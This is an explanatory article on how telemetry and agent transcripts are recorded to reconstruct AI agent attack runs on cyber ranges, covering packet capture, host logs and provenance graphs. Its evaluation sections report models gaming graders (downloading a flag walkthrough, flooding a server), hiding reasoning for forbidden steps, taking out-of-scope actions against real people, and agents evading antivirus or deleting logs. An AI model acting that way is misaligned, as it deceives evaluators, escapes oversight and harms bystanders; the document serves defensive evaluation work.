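# Recording complete telemetry to reconstruct AI attack runs

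## What is recorded when an AI agent attacks a test network

A cyber range is a test network of real or virtual machines built for others to attack. It may combine both kinds of machine, and may carry simulated traffic and copies of everyday services such as web pages and email, according to *Cyber Ranges*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST. Ranges have mostly been used to train people, but organisations that evaluate AI now also use them to test how far an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) gets through a network on its own.

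The older test for such agents is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent scores by returning a secret string, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had started to build ranges as well because flag tasks mostly run on a few Linux containers that can all reach one another, with few false leads and rarely any defensive monitoring. A range, as Ghanem uses the term, has several operating systems, firewalls between its segments, and security products placed realistically enough to test whether the agent sets them off. AISI's staff have run both kinds of test with the institute's open-source package *Inspect Cyber*, including on ranges that imitate company networks and critical national infrastructure.

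*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) presents eight ranges with a total of 156 internal hosts, of which 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 are decoys. An attack run is one attempt by an agent to attack a range, from its first instruction until it stops. In the hardest setting, the agent starts with only the address of an entry machine, and the run ends when the agent judges the task finished, or after 500 steps or two hours. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 85 minutes per run. Reconstructing a run means using stored records to work out afterwards what happened, in what order and why.

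### Four records of one login

Suppose an agent has broken into a web server. In a script there it finds the password for an account named "backup", and at 14:02 it uses that password to log in to a file server over SSH, the standard protocol for working on a remote machine by typed command. Security staff call this common step lateral movement, which *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes as pivoting from a first foothold to other systems by hijacking or elevating credentials. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) labels its own SSH scenario T1021.004, the number for this move in ATT&CK, a public list of attacker techniques.

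The login can leave traces in four places. Three contain telemetry, meaning activity records from network sensors, operating systems and security products. The fourth contains records from the agent's side.

An alert is a message that a detection rule or product produces when activity matches its criteria. Whether the login triggers an alert depends on which rules are installed. A rule against remote logins from web servers will trigger one, but a rule that counts failed logins will not, because the password worked the first time. The alert contains a time, two addresses, the name of the rule, and perhaps an account name.

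Network traffic is the second place to look. A sensor on the link between the two machines can store a full packet capture, which is a copy of every packet, or only a flow record, which summarises the connection by its endpoints, times and volume. Either would show that the web server opened a connection to the file server's SSH port at 14:02, how long it lasted and how much data went each way. SSH encrypts most of the rest, so the password, account name and commands are unreadable even in a full capture.

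Host logs record activity on the machines themselves. Operating systems can keep an audit log of events such as process starts, file access and logins, and many companies add endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software on the host that records activity, raises alerts and may block actions. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) names Windows event logs, Linux audit logs, EDR logs and system call traces as the main host sources. On the file server, the logs would show a successful password login by "backup" from the web server's address, then the programs that the session started. The login entry would not show whether the password was stolen, because a legitimate login produces the same entry. On the web server, the logs would show the SSH client starting and which process launched it. Coverage depends on the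 tool and its settings. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, records process starts and network connections, and can be set to record name lookups, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes, but it would not show how someone had configured an agent on that machine. Analysts can link the recorded processes, files and connections into a provenance graph, which shows which acted on which, and when.

The last record is the agent transcript, which contains the agent's prompts, outputs, stated reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. The harness usually writes it, and is the software that passes the model's commands to the machines and returns the results. For the login, the transcript would contain the exact command, the file server's reply, and perhaps a sentence in which the model proposes trying the backup password elsewhere. Many steps earlier, it would contain the output where the password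 first appeared. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equal to dozens of pages of text. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators also keep the task instructions and tool configuration the agent started with, and the grader's input, rubric and decision.

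The transcript is by far the easiest of the four records to read, but it contains only what the agent received or produced. If the agent starts a program in the background, the transcript records the launch but may not show what the program did afterwards. If a security product kills that program, the agent may see an unexplained error. The agent's stated reasoning is also incomplete. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined attempts by models to break the rules of AISI's hacking tests and found that models often did not reason about the forbidden action in writing. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for those steps. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

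An evaluator who controls both the attacking agent and the test network can record the agent's messages and tool calls along with the network's telemetry, and check one against the other. A company under attack has only the telemetry. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), on identifying the model behind an attack, assumes a defender who can see the network requests that reach a machine and the commands the attacker executes on it, but none of the agent's messages or tool calls. Some test ranges also limit what evaluators can record. The commercial PRO Labs featured in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) don't allow inspection of their hosts, so anyone who runs an agent there gets no host logs.

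### Why alerts alone make a poor record

Audit logs, packet captures and similar records include activity whether or not anything looks wrong, whereas an alert appears only when activity matches a rule someone has already written. With the records, an analyst can later apply a better rule and see what it would have caught. A list of alerts doesn't allow this because it omits activity that matched no rule.

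Recording host logs and network traffic as well as alerts matters most when there are no alerts. If the agent's 14:02 login to the file server raised no alert, the agent may have kept its activity below the threshold of a working rule, the network may have had no rule for this kind of login, or the server's sensor may have crashed an hour before. In a study of how well AI agents evade detection, the first explanation is a finding about the agent, and the other two are faults in the experiment. The alert list alone can't distinguish them, but host logs and traffic usually can. If the file server's log stops at 13:05 while the packet capture shows the machine still responding at 14:02, the sensor had failed. If the log contains the login and no installed rule covers it, the rule was missing.

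Lateral movement is generally hard to detect with rules. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) explains that attackers can use legitimate, widely used software and protocols, so defenders need many rules to cover the variants, and some of those rules also fire on administrators who manage machines remotely. The usual alternative, software that learns what is normal and flags departures from it, also tends to produce many false positives, because rare behaviour is often innocent. A count of alerts can therefore be too high or too low, and the size of the error depends at least as much on the rule set as on the agent.

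An alert list could mislead even when an attack triggers the defences. Liu and colleagues observed that in some of their ranges, antivirus software detected and deleted an agent's webshell, a script planted on a web server through which an attacker sends commands. Agents altered the script and quickly regained access. An alert list for such a run might include only the blocked first attempt, making the defence appear successful.

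Alerts are still worth keeping, because they take little storage and show what a defender with those particular rules would have noticed. Current agents also seem to set off plenty of them. Liu and colleagues saw agents repeatedly touch honeypots, decoy services that exist to expose intruders, and leave warning logs behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly judged in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Newer models have come out since both assessments, however, and how to measure noisiness is a separate question.

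### Why a score does not show the route

Evaluators mostly publish success rates, which don't show the steps the agent took. A flag task is scored by a string match, which Ghanem called "very kind of binary". Kirgis and colleagues object more generally that a single pass or fail discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind it.

The gap has already produced wrong results. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for solutions that its graders should not have accepted. On Cybench, a set of 40 flag tasks from past human competitions, it found that GPT-5 had downloaded a published walkthrough, searched the text for the flag format and submitted the match. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for the earlier o3. Another benchmark asked agents to exploit a specific known flaw that would send a server into an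 endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server a stream of random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was unresponsive, so the model passed. These models are old now and CAISI found successful cheating to be rare on most of its benchmarks, but in each case the score was identical to an honest one and the cheating was visible only in the transcript.

Better graders help up to a point. A web application may have several flaws of the same type, and a grader that checks only the effect cannot tell which one the agent used. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the web address in the agent's submitted exploit with the address of the intended flaw. For whole networks, they instead use markers, small files whose location on each host shows whether the agent gained ordinary or administrator access there. A full set of markers shows which machines the agent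 compromised, but not in what order or which stolen password opened which machine. The same team describes two attempts by GPT-5.5 to break into one vulnerable message server. In the first, it tried an exploit from a standard toolkit and failed, and in the other it wrote its own and got in. A success rate of one in two summarizes the pair fairly but omits this difference in method, which a defender would most want to know.

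Failures are just as ambiguous, because a score alone doesn't show whether the model refused to hack or was unable to. Twelve of the runs with Claude Opus 4.7 stopped because the model refused on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues left them out of its success rate.

### Watching a run and keeping its records

Live monitoring and retention can use the same sensors. Live monitoring is meant to stop a run that is going wrong. A person or program must decide within seconds or minutes whether to stop it, using only the data that has arrived so far, and a false alarm spoils a valid run. Retention keeps the data for later study, when analysts can take weeks, read the end of the run before the beginning, and ask questions that nobody had thought of during the run.

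An evaluator may record its runs without monitoring them live. In July 2026, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, which exposed one run in which an agent was acting against real people. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, but it later reviewed all 122 runs in the exercise and found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of them.

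Evaluators commonly reset a range between runs so that each agent faces the same network, and a reset wipes the host logs unless somebody has copied them elsewhere. An agent that gains administrator rights on a machine can also often delete or alter the logs there, which is a reason to send copies off the host during the run.

### What a reconstruction has to answer

Three questions remain once a run is over: what happened, by which path, and how noisily.

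For the invented login, the first covers the event itself and what followed, such as which files the agent opened on the file server. The second covers the intrusion path, the sequence of hosts, accounts and steps the agent used to reach its objective. A chronological list of events is not enough to establish this path. If the agent had also found an SSH key on the web server, for example, someone would have to determine whether it got in with the key or the password. The third covers noisiness, which is how much activity the agent left in the records that can be distinguished from normal use, whether or not an alert fired. A single correct login by an account that connects every night might be almost invisible, but it would be easier to notice after forty wrong guesses.

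Whether stored records can answer these questions in practice, and at what price, is an empirical matter. The evidence is of five kinds:

- Measurements of recording systems give the volume of data, the load on the machines and the share of events lost. They can establish what a complete record costs, though not whether anyone could make sense of it.
- In range experiments the evaluator controls the attack and can compare a reconstruction with what the agent really did. The weakness is the setting, since a test network may have little ordinary activity for an attacker to hide in.
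- A forensic case report, such as the one on the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, shows what investigators managed on a real network. It is a single case and gives no failure rate.
- Searches of stored runs can prove that evaluators missed something at the time. What they count is a minimum, because the search itself misses cases.
- Benchmarks of AI analysts test whether models can read attack records correctly when the right answer is known, which bears on whether anyone could afford to examine records on this scale. Their results hold for the attacks and logs that the benchmark's designers chose.

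## What packet capture shows and misses

A network sensor can record the 14:02 login only if it receives a copy of the packets, the small units in which computers send data. On a physical network, an evaluator can get that copy from a tap or a mirror port. A tap sits in the cable and may be as simple as a splitter that diverts some of the light in an optical fibre. A mirror port is a socket on a switch (the device that connects machines on a local network) that an administrator has set to copy the traffic of other sockets. Most managed switches include mirroring at no extra cost, and an administrator can start it without unplugging a cable.

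In *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring*, Zhang and Moore (2007) recorded one link through both a network tap and a mirror port, then compared the copies packet by packet. At 60–70% load, the mirror port lost nothing. At about 1,360 megabits per second, counting both directions, it lost 27% of full-size packets, roughly as expected from a port that can send only 1,000. But when they overloaded the link with the smallest packets, all of them got through, and a replay of real traffic from a university department lost less than 0.01%, so average load alone doesn't predict the loss. The mirror port also put between 9% and 46% of packets in the wrong order. The shifts were fractions of a millisecond, too short to obscure whether an agent read a file before or after it logged in. Switches have become much faster since 2007, but a mirror port still can't send more than its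 own capacity.

Mirroring can also copy a packet twice. According to *Duplicate detection methodology for IP network traffic analysis* (2013), this happens when a packet enters the switch through one monitored port and leaves through another. Anyone who counts requests or bytes has to remove the duplicates first.

Many ranges consist of virtual machines, and two machines on the same server can exchange packets that never cross a physical cable. A virtual switch, which is software, then has to copy the packets for capture. *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN* (2019) describes a setup where a rule selects which connections to copy and the switch sends the copies through a tunnel to another machine for analysis. The copied traffic has low priority, so a busy switch may slow or suspend the copying. An agent that scans the network aggressively could make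 the switch that busy.

The capture machine stamps each packet with its arrival time and writes it to a file. The *RouteNet-Gauss* (2025) testbed used a splitter to send packets to a network card that stamped them in hardware, with no measurable delay. Software stamps are less reliable. In *Towards Methodical Calibration* (2013), Nechaev, Paxson and colleagues recorded 1.6 billion packets at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with the two directions of each link on separate interfaces. About 6.9 million packets ended up out of order, so some replies seemed to precede the messages they answered.

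### One web request, recorded three ways

Besides endpoints, times and volume, a flow record usually includes TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, according to *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020). Routers can often produce these records themselves. Protocol logs contain more detail than flow records but less than a full capture. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, reads the packets, interprets the protocols it supports, and writes a log line for each connection, web request, name lookup or file.

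The example in the manual page for Zeek's *conn.log* is a web request from June 2020. A machine fetched the front page of testmyids.com, a site designed to trigger intrusion alerts, and the exchange took a quarter of a second.

| | Flow record | Zeek's logs | Full capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who and when | Addresses, ports, start and end | The same, plus an identifier that links the logs | The same for each packet |
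| Volume | 6 packets (397 bytes) out, 4 packets (511 bytes) back | The same, plus 77 and 295 bytes of content | All 10 packets |
| Course of the connection | Which flags occurred | Normal opening, data both ways, normal close | Exact sequence and timing |
| Request | Nothing | Front page of testmyids.com, requested by the program curl | Full text |
| Reply | Nothing | Success code and 39 bytes of plain text | All headers and the 39 bytes themselves |

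The page on Zeek's *http.log* shows the 39-byte reply, taken from a repeat of the request in 2026. It is the line a Unix machine returns when someone logged in as an administrator asks which account they are using. In a real attack, that reply would suggest that the intruder controlled the server. Zeek could have saved the text only if someone had configured it beforehand to keep files of that type. With a full capture, an analyst can decide afterwards whether to extract it, because Zeek also runs on stored traffic.

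Flow records also depend on the software that makes them. *ConCap* (2025) ran the same attacks in a simulated network and on a real one. Packet counts differed, but the number of flow records matched for every attack when the same program produced them. Flow counts are therefore more reliable than packet counts for comparing runs across ranges. Flow records also take up little space. *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (2024) estimates them at 1–5% of the traffic volume in two public datasets.

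### What the contents add

If the agent downloads a hacking tool over an unencrypted connection, runs it and deletes it, an analyst can still rebuild the file from the capture. If the agent controls a web server through a webshell over plain HTTP, the capture contains each command and its output.

Packet capture also preserves the contents of failed requests. An agent may send forty malformed requests before one works. A flow record might show them all as a single connection, since HTTP allows many requests on one. Zeek's web log would list each request's address and error code, but it normally records only the length of the request body. The packets show how the agent changed its attempt each time, which is often the best evidence of what it had understood about the target.

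A stored capture also lets an analyst apply rules that didn't exist at the time of the attack. *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) applied later rules for Snort, a program that compares packets with known attack patterns, to 3 TB of unsolicited traffic collected at five million cloud addresses over two years. It found 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published vulnerabilities. A rule was available before the first attack for 56% of the vulnerabilities, and a live system would have missed at least the earliest attempts on the rest. Even so, rules already available at the time covered 95% of all attempts. The researchers had to check early matches by hand, because some rules fired on any request to a certain address, including password guessing. Their servers accepted connections but never answered, so the study covers only an attacker's opening message and nothing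 after a successful break-in.

But new rules don't always find old attacks. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) ran a current set of free rules for Suricata, a program similar to Snort, over 323,154 stored packets from an old botnet called Neris. The set had 475 rules for botnets and their control traffic and 853 for trojans, but none of these fired, probably because maintainers retire rules for threats that have died out. The paper found no public archive of earlier rule sets, so an evaluator would do well to store the rules in force during a run along with its traffic.

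Retrospective searches can also work without packets. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) turned public exploit code into search rules and ran them over recorded logs. The rules found attacks on 43 of 45 vulnerabilities, compared with 32 for rules written by the security company Splunk.

Few studies directly compare full traffic with a reduced record of it, and their results differ. In *XNET* (2026), Suricata still raised 2,780 alerts on filtered traffic, but in four cases the filter had removed packets that produced alerts in the full version. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) seems to favour summaries. It replayed 50 days of suspicious traffic through Zeek's pattern matching, and Zeek flagged only connections that the paper's flow-based models had already classed as malicious. Zeek didn't flag most of the web connections because 94% of them consisted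 of an opening handshake and a reset, with no content to match. But the replay contained only traffic already selected as suspicious, so it couldn't show which attacks the flow models had missed.

### Measuring what the sensor dropped

An overloaded mirror port, network card or monitoring program will drop packets, as Zeek's developers warn. Analysts can measure the loss because TCP, the protocol that carries web and SSH traffic, numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. If a capture contains an acknowledgement for bytes that it lacks, those bytes crossed the network and the sensor missed them. By default, Zeek reports every 15 minutes the percentage of acknowledgements whose data is missing from the capture. *capture_loss.log and reporter.log*, a page in the Zeek manual, gives an example in which 41 gaps among 9,944 acknowledgements amount to a loss of 0.41%, which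 it describes as tolerable. Zeek's connection log also counts the missed bytes in each connection, so an analyst can check whether a gap fell in the connection that matters.

Nechaev and colleagues applied this test to their 957 GB of recordings. At first, some recordings appeared to have lost up to 5% of their TCP packets. About 40% of the apparent gaps were the misordered packets described earlier, and after correction only 0.12% of bytes were missing. The test doesn't work for UDP, a simpler protocol without such numbering. It also can't detect a connection that the sensor missed entirely, because the recording then contains no acknowledgements to check.

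Published attack data can be far less complete. In the Zeek forum thread *Capture Loss using pcap file*, Eva reported loss readings between 17% and 65% for an 8 GB file from CICIDS2017, a research dataset of attack traffic. Someone replied that the packets were already missing from the file. *Architectural Tactics for Big Data Cybersecurity Analytic Systems* (2018) reports that flow records can also go missing when a router or the machine collecting them can't keep up.

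Detection seems to survive a fair amount of packet loss. In *Performance Evaluation in High-Speed Networks by the Example of Intrusion Detection* (2018), as traffic rose to seven gigabits per second, Suricata analysed one and dropped the rest, but the share of attacks it caught did not change. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) simulated losses from 1% to 80% and found a clear effect on its VPN detector only above 10%. These results are less reassuring for reconstruction, because a detector can often succeed with any of several packets, while an analyst may need the single packet that contained the stolen password.

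### Encryption and session keys

Encryption hides SSH sessions and most web traffic. Zeek's manual notes that the web log has become less active in many networks since sites moved to HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. In HTTPS, the two ends agree on new secret session keys for each connection and normally discard them afterwards. Many programs can write these keys to a file if someone sets an option before starting the program. An analyst can then load the key file and the capture into a tool such as Wireshark and read the decrypted traffic.

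Keys from one end of a connection are enough to decrypt the traffic, since both ends have the same keys. An evaluator owns the attacking machine and the target, and can save the keys on whichever machine supports it. A company can do the same on its own web servers, or send its employees' traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. But if an intruder installs a program on a company machine and connects it to an outside server, the intruder controls the software at both ends, and the company may have no way to get the keys. The permanent private key of a company's web server can't decrypt recorded traffic, because the current version of the protocol uses it only to prove the server's identity.

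Even in a range, key export doesn't cover all encrypted traffic. An agent may write a tool that ignores the export option, and OpenSSH, the usual program for SSH, has no comparable setting. The evaluator would have to get the commands of the 14:02 session from the transcript or the host logs. Key export also has to be on during the run, because unsaved keys usually can't be recovered.

Without decryption keys, a sensor can still record the size and timing of each packet. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reveals about AI agents. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, from question answering to attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web shop. They then gave 13 existing traffic classifiers only packet headers, sizes and timing, with the addresses masked. All 13 separated malicious from harmless runs with over 90% accuracy, but a classifier that never raised an alarm would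 also have scored 90%, because the test set held 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. Seven of the classifiers caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the stronger ones, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

Li and colleagues captured this traffic on the agent's own machine, where it includes the agent's calls to its language model. A sensor inside an attacked network would not capture those calls, so its results could be quite different. The other detection measurements above did not test AI attackers and used material such as internet scans, malware and botnet traffic. They can't show whether published rules would match the traffic of an agent that writes its own exploits, as GPT-5.5 did in one of Liu and colleagues' runs. They also can't show whether agents fail often enough to be spotted from flow records alone.

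### Where the sensor sits

A sensor at the edge, where the network meets the internet, would record the agent breaking into the web server but not the 14:02 login to the file server, because both machines are inside the network and the packets between them never cross the edge. Flow records can have the same gap. The *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, contains flow records exported by core routers, so it would have no flow records of traffic between two machines that didn't pass through a core router.

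Sensors deep inside a network can miss traffic too. Nechaev and colleagues placed theirs directly between the machines and their switch. In 34 of 102 recordings, they found at least one pair of monitored machines that could communicate without the sensors capturing the traffic, because people had plugged extra switches into the monitored sockets, possibly without the network operators' knowledge.

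Someone who builds a range knows its layout and can avoid most of this. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, recorded 26 human attackers in four small test networks in 2025. Its *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) lists packet captures from taps at various points within each network, Zeek logs, Suricata alerts and host logs, totaling 1.3 TB.

Even a tap on every link would miss what happens inside a machine. Once logged in to the file server, the agent might exploit a flaw to gain administrator rights, search the payroll folder and delete a log. These steps need no traffic beyond the encrypted SSH session that carries the commands. An analyst needs records from the file server itself to learn which programs ran and which files they opened.

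## Tracing an intrusion through host logs and provenance graphs

On the file server, the agent's commands leave traces in the operating system. To open a file, start another program or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A logger that records these calls covers every program on the machine, even a tool the agent wrote a minute earlier that keeps no log of its own.

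*GrAALF* (Setayeshfar, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 2.5 million logged events per hour on a single computer. An analyst who finds a strange file on the server can't read them all to learn where it came from, and searching for the file's name would find only the events that mention it. A provenance graph lets the analyst follow connections from one event to the next.

### From system calls to a graph

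GrAALF, an open-source tool for searching audit logs, builds a graph from them one record at a time. If a Linux audit record shows that process 49025, a file-transfer program, read the system's password file, GrAALF represents the process and the file as two nodes joined by an edge for the read.

When a program opens a file, Linux gives it a number for that file, and the records of later reads and writes may contain only the number. GrAALF therefore keeps a table of each process's open files and looks up the number there. If the logger doesn't record a program opening a file, the analyst may not be able to tell which file it later read.

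Someone also has to choose which system calls to log. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, describes a 2024 Linux logger that records 80 of them with their arguments, but not the data that programs read or write. A graph built from such a log can show that a program read the payroll file and then sent something over the network, but not whether it sent the payroll data. System call logs also miss some exchanges between programs, such as those through shared memory. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement*, by Alam and Wang (2021), reports that other tools captured more of these exchanges by attaching to the points where the kernel checks permissions.

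*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a provenance graph as G = (S, O, E). S is the set of subjects, such as processes, and O is the set of objects they act on, such as files and network connections. E is the set of events, which are the graph's edges, and each event has a subject, an object, a time and an operation. Two nodes can have many edges between them, because a process may read the same file repeatedly.

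For tracing, each edge has to point in the direction of influence. A write edge goes from the process to the file, but a read edge goes from the file to the process, because the contents may affect what the process does next. If one edge runs from u₁ to v₁ at time t₁ and another from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂, the first event can have influenced the second only if the first edge ends where the second begins (v₁ = u₂) and is earlier (t₁ < t₂).

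### Following influence backward and forward

Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan introduced backward tracing in 2003 with a tool called BackTracker. The analyst picks a detection point, such as a file that shouldn't exist, and BackTracker makes it the first node in a graph. The node's time limit is the moment at which the analyst knows something was wrong. BackTracker then reads the log from the last event to the first. If an event affected a node in the graph before that node's time limit, BackTracker adds an edge for the event. If the source of the event isn't in the graph yet, BackTracker adds it with the time of the event as its limit.

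Suppose that at 14:10 someone finds an unfamiliar archive on the file server, and that the log contains eight events.

| | Time | Event | Direction of influence | In the backward trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | The SSH service receives data from the web server | Connection → SSH service | Yes |
| 2 | 14:02:06 | The SSH service starts a shell for "backup" | SSH service → shell | Yes |
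| 3 | 14:02:30 | The print service writes to its log | Print service → print log | No, unconnected |
| 4 | 14:03:10 | The shell starts a copying program | Shell → copier | Yes |
| 5 | 14:03:12 | The copier reads a settings file | Settings → copier | Yes |
| 6 | 14:03:15 | The copier reads the payroll file | Payroll → copier | Yes |
| 7 | 14:03:20 | The copier writes the archive | Copier → archive | Yes |
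| 8 | 14:03:30 | The copier reads the staff rota | Rota → copier | No, too late |

BackTracker adds the archive to the graph with a time limit of 14:10. It skips event 8, which affected the copier, because the copier isn't in the graph yet. Event 7 affected the archive within that limit, so BackTracker adds the copier with a limit of 14:03:20. Events 6 and 5 came before the copier's limit, so it adds the payroll and settings files. Event 4 adds the shell, event 2 adds the SSH service, and event 1 adds the connection from the web server. BackTracker leaves out event 3 because it affected only the print log.

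The copier read the rota ten seconds after it last wrote to the archive, so the archive cannot contain the rota. Without the times, event 8 would look just like event 6, and the analyst could not rule out that the copier had added the rota to the archive.

Some events last for a while, such as two processes sharing memory. King and Chen count such an event if it began before the affected node's time limit, which errs towards including too much.

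Forward tracing starts from a cause and follows only later edges. A trace from the connection in event 1 reaches the SSH service, the shell, the copier and the archive. A trace from the rota reaches the copier at 14:03:30 and stops there because the copier did nothing afterwards. Investigators usually trace backward to find the entry point, then forward from there to find the damage.

King and Chen tested BackTracker on a honeypot that attackers on the internet had broken into. One day's log held 1.2 million events. Tracing backward from one altered program reduced these to 9,825, still too many to read, and a set of filters then cut them to 28. For example, the filters removed the shell's command history file, which linked each session to all earlier ones because shells read it when they start and write to it when they exit. The remaining graph showed that the attacker had broken in through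 the web server and downloaded tools. Such filters can hide part of an attack if the attacker used one of the files they remove.

The trace of the archive ends at a connection from the web server, so the analyst has to continue it on that machine. King, Mao and colleagues extended the method to several hosts in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, starting from an alert. An analyst can join two hosts' graphs where both logs record the same connection. The hosts' clocks have to agree closely, or the time rule may discard real influence.

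Even a complete graph of both machines would lack the link between the agent finding the password and using it to log in during the invented intrusion. Between those two events, the password existed only on the agent's side, outside either machine's log. King and Chen recognised this gap for human intruders, who can remember a stolen password. For an AI agent, the transcript may supply the missing link.

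### When everything seems connected

The trace in the example includes the settings file, although the file probably had nothing to do with the theft. An edge records only possible influence, and a long-running process accumulates many edges, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* explains that a process with m inputs and n outputs may have up to m × n flows between them, whereas exact tracking would ideally need only m + n. For a web server that has received a thousand requests and sent a thousand replies, that is up to a million possible links instead of two thousand.

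*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who kept an email program and Firefox open, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails within 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a backdoor, which the user downloaded and ran. A backward trace from the backdoor led to Firefox and then to 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. Picking the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because Firefox passes file writes to a separate thread, which may perform them late.

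Their tool, BEEP, addresses this by splitting a process into units. A long-running program typically waits in a loop for the next request, email or mouse click, and each turn of the loop handles one of them. All 94 long-running programs they examined worked this way. BEEP finds these loops in a compiled program and adds instructions that log where each turn begins and ends, and where one turn passes work to another. In the Firefox case, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and still led back to the phishing email. An older method, which split processes at each network read, reduced it to 145 edges but left out the email.

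BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the logs by 12% on average. The bigger drawback is that someone has to modify every program in advance and run it through typical tasks so that BEEP can learn where the program's loops and internal hand-offs are. If those training runs skip a feature that the attacker later uses, the provenance graph may lack the corresponding link.

Taint tracking is a more exact remedy. It marks data when it enters a program and follows the mark through the program's instructions to each output. This can show which request led to which file, but Li and colleagues report that it slows programs by a factor of two to ten, or more. *ProTracer* (2016) avoids following every instruction. It logs an event only when the effect is lasting, such as a write to a file or a packet sent, and otherwise passes marks from unit to unit. It still requires modified programs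 and training runs.

Many programs already keep logs that mark where one piece of work ends and the next begins. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) adds these logs to the provenance graph. In the paper's example, an online shop received tens of thousands of requests a day, and one of them made the database disclose passwords. The database's log recorded the malicious query but not its sender, while the web server's log recorded senders but not the query, which was in the request body. The system-call graph linked the database to thousands of possible sources. By combining both logs with the graph, OmegaLog traced the query to a single request and address.

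OmegaLog slowed programs by 4% on average and didn't require modifying them or doing training runs, but it needs programs to log each piece of work. It also assumes that the attacker hasn't taken control of the order in which a program executes its instructions, which some memory-corruption exploits allow.

These results come from small numbers of cases, most of which the researchers staged. They are still direct evidence about reconstruction, because the researchers compared the traced graph with a known attack. Much of the later research tests whether software can find an attack in a provenance graph without starting from a detection point.

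### Detectors on DARPA data and on real machines

Most of these detectors learn what is normal, and researchers have mainly tested them on data from DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2015, DARPA began a four-year programme called Transparent Computing. The programme's two best-known datasets, E3 and E5, came out in 2018 and 2020, and a related one, OpTC, also came out in 2020. All three contain host activity recorded during exercises in which one team attacked and another defended.

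In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the DARPA data with logs from two security services at a large technology company, covering about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. They found the ordinary activity in the DARPA data too simple. For over 96% of processes in E3, more than four-fifths of their activity had appeared in earlier logs. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and around 20% had no activity that appeared in earlier logs.

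The DARPA records also include each attack from its beginning, whereas a real intruder may have arrived before logging began. Every process, file and connection in the records has an identifier, which real logs may lack. The choice of identifier affects both the graph and the detection results. When Xiao and colleagues identified network connections by destination address alone, one graph had 4,463 nodes. Including ports raised the count to 24,623. One detector's score ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 depending on the identification scheme.

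That score is the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious node as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The team ran five leading detectors (Magic, Flash, Orthrus, NodLink and Kairos) with their published settings, and the table shows averages and ranges across the five. The sandboxes in the table are clean machines on which the team staged its own attacks.

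| Training data | Test data | Average AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.87 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.51 | 0.19–0.85 |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows sandbox | 0.60 | 0.26–0.84 |
| Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.49 | 0.23–0.72 |
| Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.64 | 0.41–0.93 |
| Linux cloud server before an attack | Same server during a real cryptocurrency-mining attack | 0.61 | 0.39–0.92 |
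| Windows machine already infected | Same machine during real data theft | 0.57 | 0.42–0.94 |

Xiao and colleagues report that detectors lose 27 points when the machine changes and 38 when the operating system changes. The 38-point loss applies only to detectors trained on Linux and tested on Windows. For detectors trained on Windows and tested on Linux, the average rose from a very low start because the Windows training data was more varied.

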